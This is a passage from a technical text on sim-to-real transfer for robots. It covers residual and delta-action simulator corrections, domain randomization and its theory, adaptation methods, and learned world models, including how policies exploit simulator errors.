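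The physical robot fell at its first step when its policy was trained without this network. With a policy trained using the network, ANYmal followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best earlier controller on the same robot. It also ran 25% faster than its previous record.

An actuator network needs torque measurements, which ANYmal's joints provide but many robots lack. Shi describes a variant that uses reinforcement learning to find extra torques that make the simulated robot reproduce a recorded movement.

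The air flowing around a fast drone's rotors and body is hard to model, so researchers can correct the simulator by adding an extra force. According to a survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2021) trained a network to supply the forces and torques that their aerodynamic model of a quadrotor left out. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) also fitted residual forces to real flights and used them to train a drone that beat human champions. The survey also lists this drone among the successes of parameter fitting and domain randomization, so its wins don't show how much the extra forces helped.

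A *delta-action model* changes the command before it reaches the simulated motors. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, write the corrected simulator as

$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\pi^{\Delta}$ is the correction. They record a Unitree G1 humanoid with motion capture, place the simulated robot in a recorded state, and apply the recorded command plus the correction. The correction earns reward when the next simulated state matches the recorded one, and loses reward for being large.

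Suppose a weak motor moves the real knee only 80% as far as commanded, while the simulated knee moves the full distance. The trained correction shrinks simulated commands by a fifth. Retraining then produces a policy that commands a larger movement or uses a different one that the weak knee can manage. The engineers leave out the correction when running the policy on the robot, because the real motor already shrinks the movement. Gao and colleagues report that this method tracked agile motions such as jumps more accurately than parameter fitting or domain randomization did.

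### A quadruped on its hind legs

Dao and Fern measured the effect of a correction on a physical Go2 that walked on its hind legs. The correction is a network that adds torque at each joint. They fitted it to 64 four-second recordings, less than five minutes of data in total, and retrained the policy with the correction in place. The table gives the robot's distance from the intended point after four seconds, calculated from their measurements along two axes.

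| Command | Original policy (m) | Retrained policy (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.5 m/s | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Backward at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Sideways at 0.5 m/s, one direction | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sideways at 0.5 m/s, other direction | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Turn on the spot, one direction | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Turn on the spot, other direction | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Walking improved in every direction. When turning in one direction, the robot drifted further from its starting position than before, although its final heading was more accurate. The researchers measured positions by hand, to within about 5 cm, so the smallest differences are unreliable. The retrained policy's extra training is unlikely to explain the large gains, because the original policy already had almost no drift in simulation.

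Corrections of this kind can also make a simulator worse. In a simulated test where only six friction and inertia values were wrong, fitting those values restored nearly all the lost performance. The networks gave no improvement at best, because they had many more weights to fit and the search often got stuck. Some networks were fitted to match only one step at a time, and they predicted longer runs so poorly that retraining made the policy worse.

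A correction can also compensate for an error in another part of the simulator. *Contact-UAN* (2026) describes a model that adjusts motor commands and leaves the engine's contact calculation unchanged. If a real foot slips on wet grass and the simulated foot doesn't, this correction can only imitate the slip by moving the leg differently, and it may then move the leg that way on dry ground too. *QuadVerse* (2026) fits the terrain contact first for this reason. It then trains an action correction on about ten minutes of real walking and limits the correction's size.

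*TAM* (2026) points out that a learned correction is usually tied to one set of commands, task or round of data collection, so a new policy may need new recordings. *World Translation* (2026) adds that these methods assume a robot's recent history reveals whatever the sensors cannot measure directly. Dao and Fern's network receives only three consecutive readings of each joint's position and speed, which are unlikely to reveal a motor's temperature, for example.

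### Values that work in one simulator

A fitted parameter can also compensate for a fault in the engine's solver, as probably happened with the cube tosses in the second section. For example, the square friction limit in PhysX is up to 41% too high along its diagonals. If the real table has μ = 0.3 and every recorded strike sends the block along a diagonal, the fit will return μ = 0.21, because 0.21 × √2 is about 0.3. The simulator will then predict those strikes correctly.

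For a strike along one of the square's axes, the engine applies a coefficient of only 0.21 and predicts a slide of 71 cm, but the real block travels 50 cm. Using the same value in an engine with a circular limit would give the wrong distance in every direction. So the value labelled as the table's friction in the settings file is not the table's actual friction.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), writing about Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that parameters identified in one simulator may not carry over to another, because the engines and their solvers differ. A team that has spent months tuning one simulator to its robot therefore finds it too much work to switch. They call this "simulator lock-in".

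They also argue that a more faithful model can make learning harder. Early in training, the policy tries random joint targets, and the controller at each joint converts the distance to the target into a torque. A heavy robot needs stiff controllers to hold itself up. By their estimate, making a robot c times larger in every dimension multiplies the required stiffness by c⁴ but the available torque by only c³. In a robot twice as large, the same random change in target therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. The motors quickly reach their limits, and the policy learns little. Softer controllers make learning easier, but policies trained with them transfer badly.

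The team used two simulators for Apollo. They first trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified robot with soft controllers, no joint friction, no delay and no torque limits. They also trained a network alongside this policy to predict the robot's next joint angles and body positions. They then trained a second policy in MuJoCo to follow those predictions, using a detailed model that they had tuned against the physical robot. The second policy ran on Apollo with no further training.

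The two models differed in friction, delay and the torque that a command produces, so the first policy's commands would not have worked in the second simulator. But a knee angle means the same thing in both, so the team could transfer the movement. The paper gives no figures for how well Apollo walked and does not compare this approach with training in MuJoCo alone. It shows that the approach can work, but the claim that fidelity slowed learning rests on the scaling argument and the team's experience.

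### Movements outside the recordings

A successful fit makes the simulator agree with the robot on the recorded movements, and often on similar ones. Dao and Fern tied a real spring to one leg of their Go2, and the original policy could no longer walk sideways at 1 m/s in one direction. They fitted the simulator to recordings of slower movements, and the policy retrained in it could walk at that speed in that direction. When walking forward, the original policy ended up about 2 m from its target, and the retrained one about 30 cm.

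*Probabilistic Inference of Simulation Parameters via Parallel Differentiable Simulation* notes that a policy from a fitted simulator can perform well even if the simulator is inaccurate. Accepting some inaccuracy can even help. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which choosing a model's parameters for good control worked better than using the most probable values. An engineer who only needs the robot to push blocks can accept the wrong mass, but should not use the same simulator to plan a lift.

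The fitting loop also needs a policy that already works to some extent. Dao and Fern tried their method on Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics. The robot fell over on every attempt to walk backwards, so their recordings contained no backward walking. The search found no correction that made the simulated Digit fall in the same way, and the retrained policies still failed on the robot.

Adding the falls to the data would not have solved the problem. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and its policy sends erratic commands because training runs usually end before that point. The search could also match a recorded fall by making any change that causes the simulated robot to collapse, such as giving it unrealistically weak motors, even if something else caused the real fall. The Go2 on its hind legs was easier to correct because it had drifted off course without falling,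 so the program had recordings of walking to fit.

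## Domain randomization: training on many simulators at once

Fitting a simulator requires recordings from the robot, and a robot that falls over immediately produces few useful ones. *Domain randomization* can start without recordings. The engineer gives each uncertain parameter a range instead of a single value, then trains one policy across many versions of the simulator, with parameters drawn from those ranges. The policy usually runs on the physical robot without further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*.

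Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ again be the expected return in a simulator with parameters θ, and $p(\theta)$ the distribution the engineer has chosen. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

The algorithm adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a θ and sets the simulator's masses, friction and delays accordingly. The policy does not receive θ, so the same weights must work for every draw.

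### Exploits under randomization

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) adopted the method partly because policies tend to exploit the quirks of a single simulator. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points when the contact stiffness is within a narrow window and 0 otherwise, while an ordinary gait earns 60 at any stiffness. If the simulator's stiffness is fixed within that window, training finds the exploit. If the stiffness varies and the window covers 2% of its range, the exploit averages only 2 points, so training favors the ordinary gait.

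Nick Jakobi, who had worked on the Khepera experiments, proposed this idea in 1997 under the name "radical envelope of noise". He separated the features of a simulation that the robot's behaviour should depend on from those included only to make the program run. He varied the unwanted features so much from trial to trial that no controller could rely on them. He also varied the useful features a little, so that controllers would tolerate small errors in them.

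Randomization cannot remove an exploit that works in every version of the simulator. The hide-and-seek agents in the third section could push themselves along without touching the ground, and could have done so with any mass or friction. An error in the engine's contact formula also appears in every version, unless the engineer varies the formula itself or trains in a second engine.

### A range for the block's friction

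Suppose the designer of the block task knows only that μ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A strike at 1.92 m/s sends the block 62.5 cm if μ is 0.3 and 37.5 cm if μ is 0.5. The block misses the mark by at most 12.5 cm, and no other single strike speed guarantees a smaller miss.

Domain randomization maximizes the average return, so it produces a slightly different strike. If every μ in the range is equally likely, the best strike on average is at 1.95 m/s, which misses by 6.35 cm on average and by 14.5 cm at worst. The strike for μ = 0.4 alone misses by an average of 6.45 cm over the same range, so randomization barely improves a policy that gets only one strike.

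Randomization helps much more if the policy can observe where the block stops and strike again. A block that stops at 62.5 cm after the 1.92 m/s strike must have a μ of 0.3. A second strike at 0.86 m/s from the far side then brings it back 12.5 cm to the mark. A policy trained across the range can learn this correction because the block stops in a different place each time. In a single simulator, the first strike always works, so the policy gets no practice at correcting a miss.

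If the true μ is 0.2, the same first strike sends the block 94 cm, which is 44 cm past the mark. The friction formula still holds, so a policy that had learned it exactly could recover. But a neural network trained on this range has had no practice with blocks that stop beyond 62.5 cm, so nobody knows how it will respond. If it acts as though μ were 0.3, the nearest value in its training, the return strike sends the block back 66 cm instead of 44, leaving it 22 cm from the mark on the other side.

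### Why memory matters

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give a theory that explains both the successful correction and the failure outside the range. In their setup, the program picks one of M simulators at random for each run, and the policy receives no input identifying it. They assume that one of the M simulators behaves exactly as the real world does (realizability) and that training finds the policy with the best average return.

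They measure success by the policy's *shortfall*, which is the return of the best possible policy for the real robot minus the return of the trained policy. Unlike the performance gap, the shortfall is large for a robot that does nothing.

The main argument is short. Suppose there is some policy with a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls across all M simulators add up to at most MC. None of them can be negative. Even if the entire total came from one simulator, the shortfall there would be no more than MC. Since the real world is one of the simulators,

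$$\text{shortfall on the real robot} \le MC.$$

The remaining step is to show that a policy with a small C exists. Such a policy needs memory so that it can try actions whose results differ between simulators, rule out the simulators that do not match what it observes, and then act as well as possible for those that remain. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, this testing adds little to the shortfall, which grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps H.

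If some simulators are nearly alike, the shortfall grows roughly with √H. A run 100 times as long has about ten times the shortfall, so the shortfall per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid this √H growth in the worst case. A policy without memory can repeat the same mistake at every step, so its shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

The theorems also require that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, on average. Otherwise the shortfall can again grow in proportion to H, because a test may do damage that the robot cannot undo. For example, a legged robot that learns how slippery the floor is by falling can use that information only if it can get up again.

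### Ninety-five parameters at once

The argument must change when μ can take any value in a range, because no draw will match the real table exactly. Chen and colleagues then require that simulators close to the real world give the trained policy similar returns. If a draw is close enough with probability q, the bound becomes C/q plus a small error for the remaining difference.

That probability can be tiny when there are many parameters. Suppose a draw counts as close only if every parameter falls within a particular half of its range. With ten parameters, this happens about once in 1,000 draws. With the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized, it happens about once in 4 × 10²⁸ draws.

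*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) raises this difficulty and concludes that the engineer needs strong prior knowledge of the real system to choose a useful distribution. The paper analyses an alternative, *robust adversarial training*, which looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall over the whole set of simulators. For the block, that policy is the strike at 1.92 m/s. The real world still has to be in the set, but it does not matter how rarely a random draw would land near it. The paper's guarantee covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to a foot hitting the ground, which is far from linear.

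Peng and colleagues' policy nevertheless transferred to a physical arm, so the bound for domain randomization is far too pessimistic in practice, probably because many parameters hardly affect the task. If the mass of one link in the arm makes little difference to how a puck slides, a sampled simulator with the wrong mass is still close enough.

### Ranges fitted to recordings

Recordings from the robot can supply some of the prior knowledge. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study methods that fit a distribution over the parameters before training begins. Usually this is a Gaussian with mean and spread φ, chosen to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible:

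$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_i \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the recorded next state. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate. With unlimited data, the method therefore becomes ordinary system identification.

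The real robot must behave like some member of the simulator family, and the recordings must include movements that reveal the parameters. If the recordings leave some parameters undetermined, as the steady pushes in the previous section did, fitting can only narrow the choice to a set of distributions that explain the data equally well.

Fickinger and colleagues also consider a robot outside the family. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let Δ be the largest total-variation distance between the fitted simulator's predictions and reality. Over H steps, the policy's shortfall on the robot is at most its shortfall in the fitted simulator plus a penalty of

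$$2H^2\Delta.$$

The theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2. In a run of 100 steps, the return is at most 100, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.005. If no distribution over the available simulators reproduces the real behaviour, more recordings cannot remove the penalty.

These results concern the limit of unlimited data, and fitted ranges can be useful with far less. Fickinger and colleagues cite a method, DROPO (2023), that transferred better than hand-chosen uniform ranges on standard benchmarks. Aljalbout and colleagues add that DROPO's ranges can compensate for unmodelled effects. On the sticky table in the second section, for example, no single μ matched both gentle and hard strikes, but a range from 0.26 to 0.33 at least prepares the policy for either.

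### Random colours and a sliding puck

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularized the method with a vision experiment. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, they trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, moved the lights, and added up to ten other objects to the table, without trying to make the images realistic. They also varied the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, so they didn't have to measure the real camera's position exactly. Since an object's colour changed from image to image, the network could recognize it only by its size and shape.

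They tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs of eight simple objects, such as a cone and a cube. The average error across objects was 1.0 cm when the object was alone, 1.2 cm with others nearby and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid it. These figures are for the best of six training settings, so they may slightly understate the error. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomization had not closed the performance gap. But the networks were accurate enough to guide a robot that picked objects out of clutter.

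Later results with randomized images were mixed. According to *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022), Tobin's group trained a grasp planner only on synthetic images in a follow-up, and the planner succeeded in 80% of real attempts. A visual navigation policy from another group succeeded in 72% of attempts in simulation but 46% in the real world.

Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to motion, using a task in which a seven-joint Fetch arm pushes a puck to a random target. They randomized the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table and the strength of the joint controllers. Most of these stayed fixed during a run. The sensor noise changed at every step, and so did the time between commands, which roughly modeled delays in the real controller.

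Peng and colleagues used a *recurrent* network as the policy, which carries memory from step to step. They gave it no estimate of friction or mass. It could build a summary from how the arm and puck had moved so far, so nobody had to decide in advance which parameters to estimate. They report that the policy reliably pushed the physical puck to its target, about as well as in simulation, and tolerated large calibration errors.

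### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018, OpenAI used randomization to train a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation. According to Chen and colleagues, the program drew friction and joint damping from continuous ranges and also varied the objects' appearance. The policy had memory, which let it adapt as it handled the block.

In OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's cube experiment, a conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a trained policy had to turn them with one robotic hand. Ilge Akkaya and colleagues used *automatic domain randomization* instead of setting the width of every range manually. As Aljalbout and colleagues describe, this method widened the ranges as the policy succeeded, so training began with easy conditions and added harder ones only when the policy could succeed at the current ones. The physical hand solved cubes but usually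 failed on the hardest scrambles.

### Recent zero-shot results

Seo and colleagues trained humanoid controllers in 15 minutes with randomized dynamics and random pushes, and the controllers transferred zero-shot. In a 2026 lecture, Shi shows a more athletic feat: a humanoid kicks off a wall into a flip, turning at up to 890 degrees per second, using only its internal sensors. Other humanoids in the lecture use vision to do parkour or cross difficult terrain. A small timing error at the wall could ruin the flip, so the simulation must have been accurate enough in the respects the flip depended on.

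The lecture gives no success rates for these robots, so the demonstrations show what a transferred policy can do but not how reliably. Because they also combine randomization with other methods, such as imitation of recorded human movements, they cannot show how much randomization contributed.

Direct comparisons are better evidence on that point. Physical robots did better with randomization than without it in the experiments of Muratore and colleagues and in *DrEureka*, both described earlier. The *DrEureka* speed with randomization came from the best of several policies, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

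### Adapting while the robot runs

A policy with memory already adapts in a sense. *Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for a quadruped in 2021, makes this a separate part of the program. Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder g compresses the simulator's true parameters into a short list of numbers z, and the policy receives z along with the robot's state:

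$$z = g(\theta), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, z).$$

The physical robot has no access to θ, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate z from the robot's recent states and actions. Training minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the true z. The robot then runs the policy with the estimate, which the network keeps updating as the robot walks.

The estimate does not need to recover each physical parameter. For example, a policy that only pushes a block steadily needs just the product of mass and friction coefficient, which z can store as one number.

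Shi compares domain randomization to robust control, which seeks one controller that works across a range of conditions. He compares methods like RMA to adaptive control, which changes the controller's behaviour as conditions change. Engineers can combine the two, and the adaptive part needs randomized training because it would have nothing to learn if θ never varied. If the real robot differs in a way the training didn't include, the estimated z may not correspond to anything useful.

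### A quadruped that walked without it

In 2020, Zhaoming Xie and colleagues published *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, a study of the Laikago quadruped. Their policies walked on the physical robot without randomized dynamics or adaptation on the robot, although earlier work with the same robot model had used such methods. They concluded that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Other design decisions also affected a policy's robustness.

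This result is consistent with the comparisons above. Training on varied physics adds little when a gait is as insensitive to the simulator's errors as the slow push in the first section was to friction. In an extreme example from Shi, physical robots picked up a cup and unplugged a charger by replaying a fixed series of commands computed in simulation, with no feedback.

Xie and colleagues studied only one robot, and others may tolerate less error. Still, their finding weakens the common inference that randomization is responsible when a policy trained with it works on the robot. Supporting that inference requires also testing a policy trained without randomization.

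### What wider ranges cost

An engineer who fears that the real table lies outside the range can widen it, but the policy then has to compromise more. For a single strike and a friction range from $\mu_{\min}$ to $\mu_{\max}$, the smallest possible worst-case miss in centimetres is

$$50 \times \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\min}}.$$

The table shows the strike that achieves it for several ranges centred on 0.4.

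| Range of μ | Strike (m/s) | Worst miss in range (cm) | Miss if μ = 0.4 (cm) | Miss if μ = 0.2 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 only | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.92 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 43.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.72 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.31 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 6.3 |

Each wider range leads to a gentler strike, which does worse on an ordinary table. (The miss in the bottom right corner is small only because this strike happens to suit a μ of about 0.18.) As the lower end of the range approaches zero, the strike with the smallest worst miss becomes so gentle that the block hardly moves, and that miss approaches 50 cm, the same as for leaving the block alone. A walking policy trained for everything from ice to rubber may likewise take short, careful steps on a dry floor. Memory reduces this loss of performance, but the policy still has to move carefully until it has estimated the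 floor's friction.

Maximizing the average return over the range has a different weakness, in that the policy may fail under rare conditions. If icy floors make up 1% of the draws, a policy that always falls on ice loses only 1% of its possible return, and training may still produce that policy if it walks faster on other floors.

Randomization also makes learning harder because the same action in the same state can lead to different results under different parameters, so the program needs more data to tell whether a change in the policy helped. Peng and colleagues reduced this problem with an "omniscient critic", a second network that estimates future reward and, unlike the policy, receives the true parameters. When the critic has the friction value, for example, it can account for more of the variation in reward. The critic is used only in simulation, so the robot never needs those values.

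People also have to choose what to randomize. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges only of parameters that someone has listed, and fitting the ranges depends on the same list. If nobody thinks to include the cable trailing from the arm, randomizing friction will not add a cable to the simulator, though randomization may still cover some of the cable's effects.

### Random forces in place of missing physics

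Engineers commonly add noise to a robot's observations and actions during training, vary its delays, and push it at random moments. These disturbances do not have to represent specific real events. For example, a trailing cable exerts a force at some point on a robot arm, so a policy that has learned to keep the arm on its path against random forces of the same size may also resist the cable's pull, even though the simulator contains no cable.

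In symbols, the training program adds a random disturbance $w_t$ to the simulator's prediction:

$$s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t,a_t) + w_t.$$

If the disturbances are varied enough, they sometimes equal the difference between the simulator's prediction and the real robot's next state, so training can produce that state. This makes realizability easier to satisfy one step at a time, but it does not establish whether the model's variables still represent the right things. A later section covers that question.

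The timing of disturbances over many steps matters as well as their size. Suppose a 10 kg robot receives a new random sideways force 50 times a second, with a standard deviation of 10 newtons. The forces mostly cancel out, and if nothing resisted them, the robot's sideways speed after one second would typically be about 0.14 m/s. A cable pulling steadily with 10 newtons would bring it to 1 m/s in the same time. Brief random forces are poor preparation for a steady pull, so the training also needs to include sustained forces.

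Feedback can make up for some of the remaining difference. On the sticky table, a policy trained for a constant μ between 0.3 and 0.5 would begin with its usual strike at 1.92 m/s, and the block would stop at 58.4 cm. That distance implies a μ of 0.32, which is too high for gentler strikes, so the return strike would send the block back 10.9 cm instead of 8.4 cm. But the block would then be only 2.5 cm from the mark, and the policy could observe its new position and strike again.

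## Learned simulators and training on physical hardware

Parameter fitting and randomization usually start from a physics engine that people wrote. Engineers can replace the engine with a *learned simulator*, or world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what happens next, so nobody has to write a friction law. Learned simulators can therefore help test whether simulator exploits come only from mistakes in hand-written physics or from optimizing against any stand-in for the world. Policies trained in learned simulators should show exploits only if the second explanation is right.

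### Training a simulator from recordings

The engineer records a robot's states and commands, then adjusts the network's weights φ to reduce its prediction error:

$$\min_\phi \sum_t \left\| s_{t+1} - f_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right\|^2.$$

This resembles system identification, but φ contains perhaps a million network weights with no physical meaning instead of a few masses and friction coefficients. The network can represent friction that rises with speed, as on the sticky table, even if nobody thought to model it. But it has to learn everything from the recordings, including that a floor stops a falling robot.

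To train a policy, the program starts from a recorded state and lets the policy choose a command. The network predicts the next state, the program calculates the reward from that state, and the policy chooses the next command. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in a physics engine.

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can grow. A network that overestimated the robot's speed by 1% at every step would predict 2.7 times the true speed after 100 steps. Training on single steps does not expose this problem because each prediction starts from a recorded state, so many developers also train the network on sequences of its own predictions.

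### Monsters that never fired

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a task in the video game Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at it. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two networks. One compressed each image into 64 numbers, and the other, which had memory, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then used artificial evolution to train a small controller entirely inside this model.

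In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the modelled monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, which the real game's rules don't allow. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

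Adding randomness made the model harder to exploit. The model predicts a probability distribution over what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from it.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

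At the lowest temperature, the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The policy trained at that temperature did no better in the game than random play, which averaged 210. Because the model left out this danger, the policy could fail without the agent finding a clever exploit.

At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the game than in the model and beat the best score on a public leaderboard, 820. So a learned simulator that could not keep track of the number of monsters still produced a good policy. But someone had to test the policies in the game to find the right temperature, because the policy that scored highest in the model was the worst of the five in the game.

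### An audit of a simulator for ANYmal D

The "real" environment in that experiment was another program. The Robotic World Model (RWM) applies the same approach to the ANYmal D quadruped. Its network takes the last 32 states and joint commands as input. Each state has 45 numbers describing the body's motion and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. A follow-up, RWM-U, trains policies from recorded data without a physics engine, and its developers transferred such policies to the physical robot.

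Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the developers' released code, recording and trained model. Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs and training gradients matched the original exactly. The tests also supported RWM's main training claim. Networks trained on their own eight-step predictions were more accurate over 368 steps (7.4 seconds) than networks trained on single steps in all ten held-out test episodes. The single-step networks were slightly more accurate when predicting only one step ahead.

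The released recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls in it. Singh trained three simulators on this recording and then trained a policy in each. At most 0.2% of the episodes in these simulators ended in a predicted fall. In the later test of these policies, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

Those 80 episodes ran in a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D that Singh built by hand, not on a robot. The audit therefore shows a failure to transfer from a learned simulator to a physics engine. The test was not impossibly hard, since the developers' own policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in the same model.

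The released model did much better than Singh's versions. In a pilot test, a policy trained in it fell in 10% of episodes. Two policies from a later test fell more often, in 37% of episodes on average, but they still walked. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where standing still scores 0.07 and the developers' policy scores 0.94. Singh's budget allowed only 500 training updates per policy, so longer training might have improved them.

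The failed policies had higher returns during training, between 3.8 and 5.1 in Singh's simulators, compared with 2.1 for the pilot policy in the released model. Their simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the pilot policy.

The absence of falls in the training data helps explain this. A network that has seen only good walking has no examples of what happens when the robot leans too far, so training can lead the policy into such states without losing reward. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Singh checked eight falls of the released model's own policy and the model predicted none of them. The released model also had about 750 times as much training data, and its reward included a penalty for uncertainty that the three failed simulators lacked.

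Singh next trained simulators on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, generated by many policies and by random motion. One of them predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none inside the released model. Singh attributes part of the problem to poor scaling of the state variables and too few updates when training these simulators.

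In a final experiment, Singh avoided those mistakes by training 18 copies of the released model a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed. Twenty further updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause such failures. Accuracy on recorded walking did not indicate how the simulator would behave in the states that a half-trained policy visits.

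This is detailed work by one author, on one robot and one gait, and nobody has replicated it. All 18 copies come from a single model, so simulators built another way might behave differently.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

One countermeasure is to keep the policy close to the data. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

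where u estimates how wrong the model may be and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the return that a model error could add, the policy's score in the model cannot exceed its real return. An exploit then no longer pays.

The difficulty is estimating u. A common method is to train several networks on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose five networks are trained on strikes on the block at 1 to 2 m/s. They will predict similar distances for a strike at 1.5 m/s, but may predict very different distances for one at 4 m/s. The method fails if all five make the same mistake.

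RWM-U uses five predictors that share most of their network. Singh found that their disagreement tracked which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error at 100 steps, but was much too small. A well-calibrated standard deviation would cover about 68% of outcomes, and this one covered 4.6%.

A single larger λ can't correct the disagreement at every step, because the factor by which it is too small changes with the number of steps. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to cover 68% of outcomes at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so a λ tuned for the first step is almost five times too small by the hundredth. Correcting each step separately fixed most of this on the released data, but very large errors were still more common than expected from the corrected estimate.

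A penalty can also be so large that a policy scores better by falling than by walking. Suppose each step of walking earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 1.2 points. A policy that walks for 100 steps ends with −20 points, while one that falls after the first step ends with −0.2. Something similar happened in one of Singh's simulators trained on 6 million steps. During policy training, the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one because the policy had learned to end it immediately.

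### Training the model where policies would exploit it

A penalty keeps the policy away from the model's errors but leaves them in place. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to find and correct the errors that matter most to policies. They look for the simulator $\hat M$ whose largest performance gap, over all policies, is as small as possible:

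$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|.$$

Here $M$ is the real environment and $V_\pi$ is the return of policy π, so the quantity inside is the performance gap from the first section. This is a *minimax* problem, like a game in which one player picks the policy with the largest gap and the other changes the simulator to reduce it.

Searching all policies for the largest gap is impractical, so they replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement-learning task. The robot moves in the real environment, but its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error there. If $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the highest return any policy can earn in this task, then

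$$\max_\pi \left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right| \le \gamma L\, V^*_{\text{err}}.$$

The constant L limits how fast the expected return can change between nearby states. If no policy can accumulate much prediction error, the performance gap cannot be large for any of them.

Dann and colleagues call this result a duality, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. A policy that finds large errors may have no performance gap. Their own example of irrelevant noise is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static makes large prediction errors, but they do not affect the return. The bound is also useful only when L is small, and contact can make L very large.

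In the resulting method, a network called a critic learns to distinguish real next states from predicted ones. A data-collecting policy earns reward for reaching places where the two differ, and the simulator trains on the data it collects there. In a simple navigation test, an agent had to cross a gap in a wall where a strong wind pushed it down. Random data rarely covered the gap, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The critic picked out that region, and later rounds of data corrected the error.

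In five control tasks, the researchers deliberately gave the first simulator little data on difficult events such as ground contact. Their method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, compared with a simulator trained only on the original data. For a pendulum, the error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the network became less accurate in regions that mattered less.

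In the most relevant test, new policies trained entirely inside the finished simulators came close to the best possible return in the original environment, over five runs on each of four tasks. Policies trained in a standard simulator, whose data came from a policy that was only trying to do the task, failed on three of the four.

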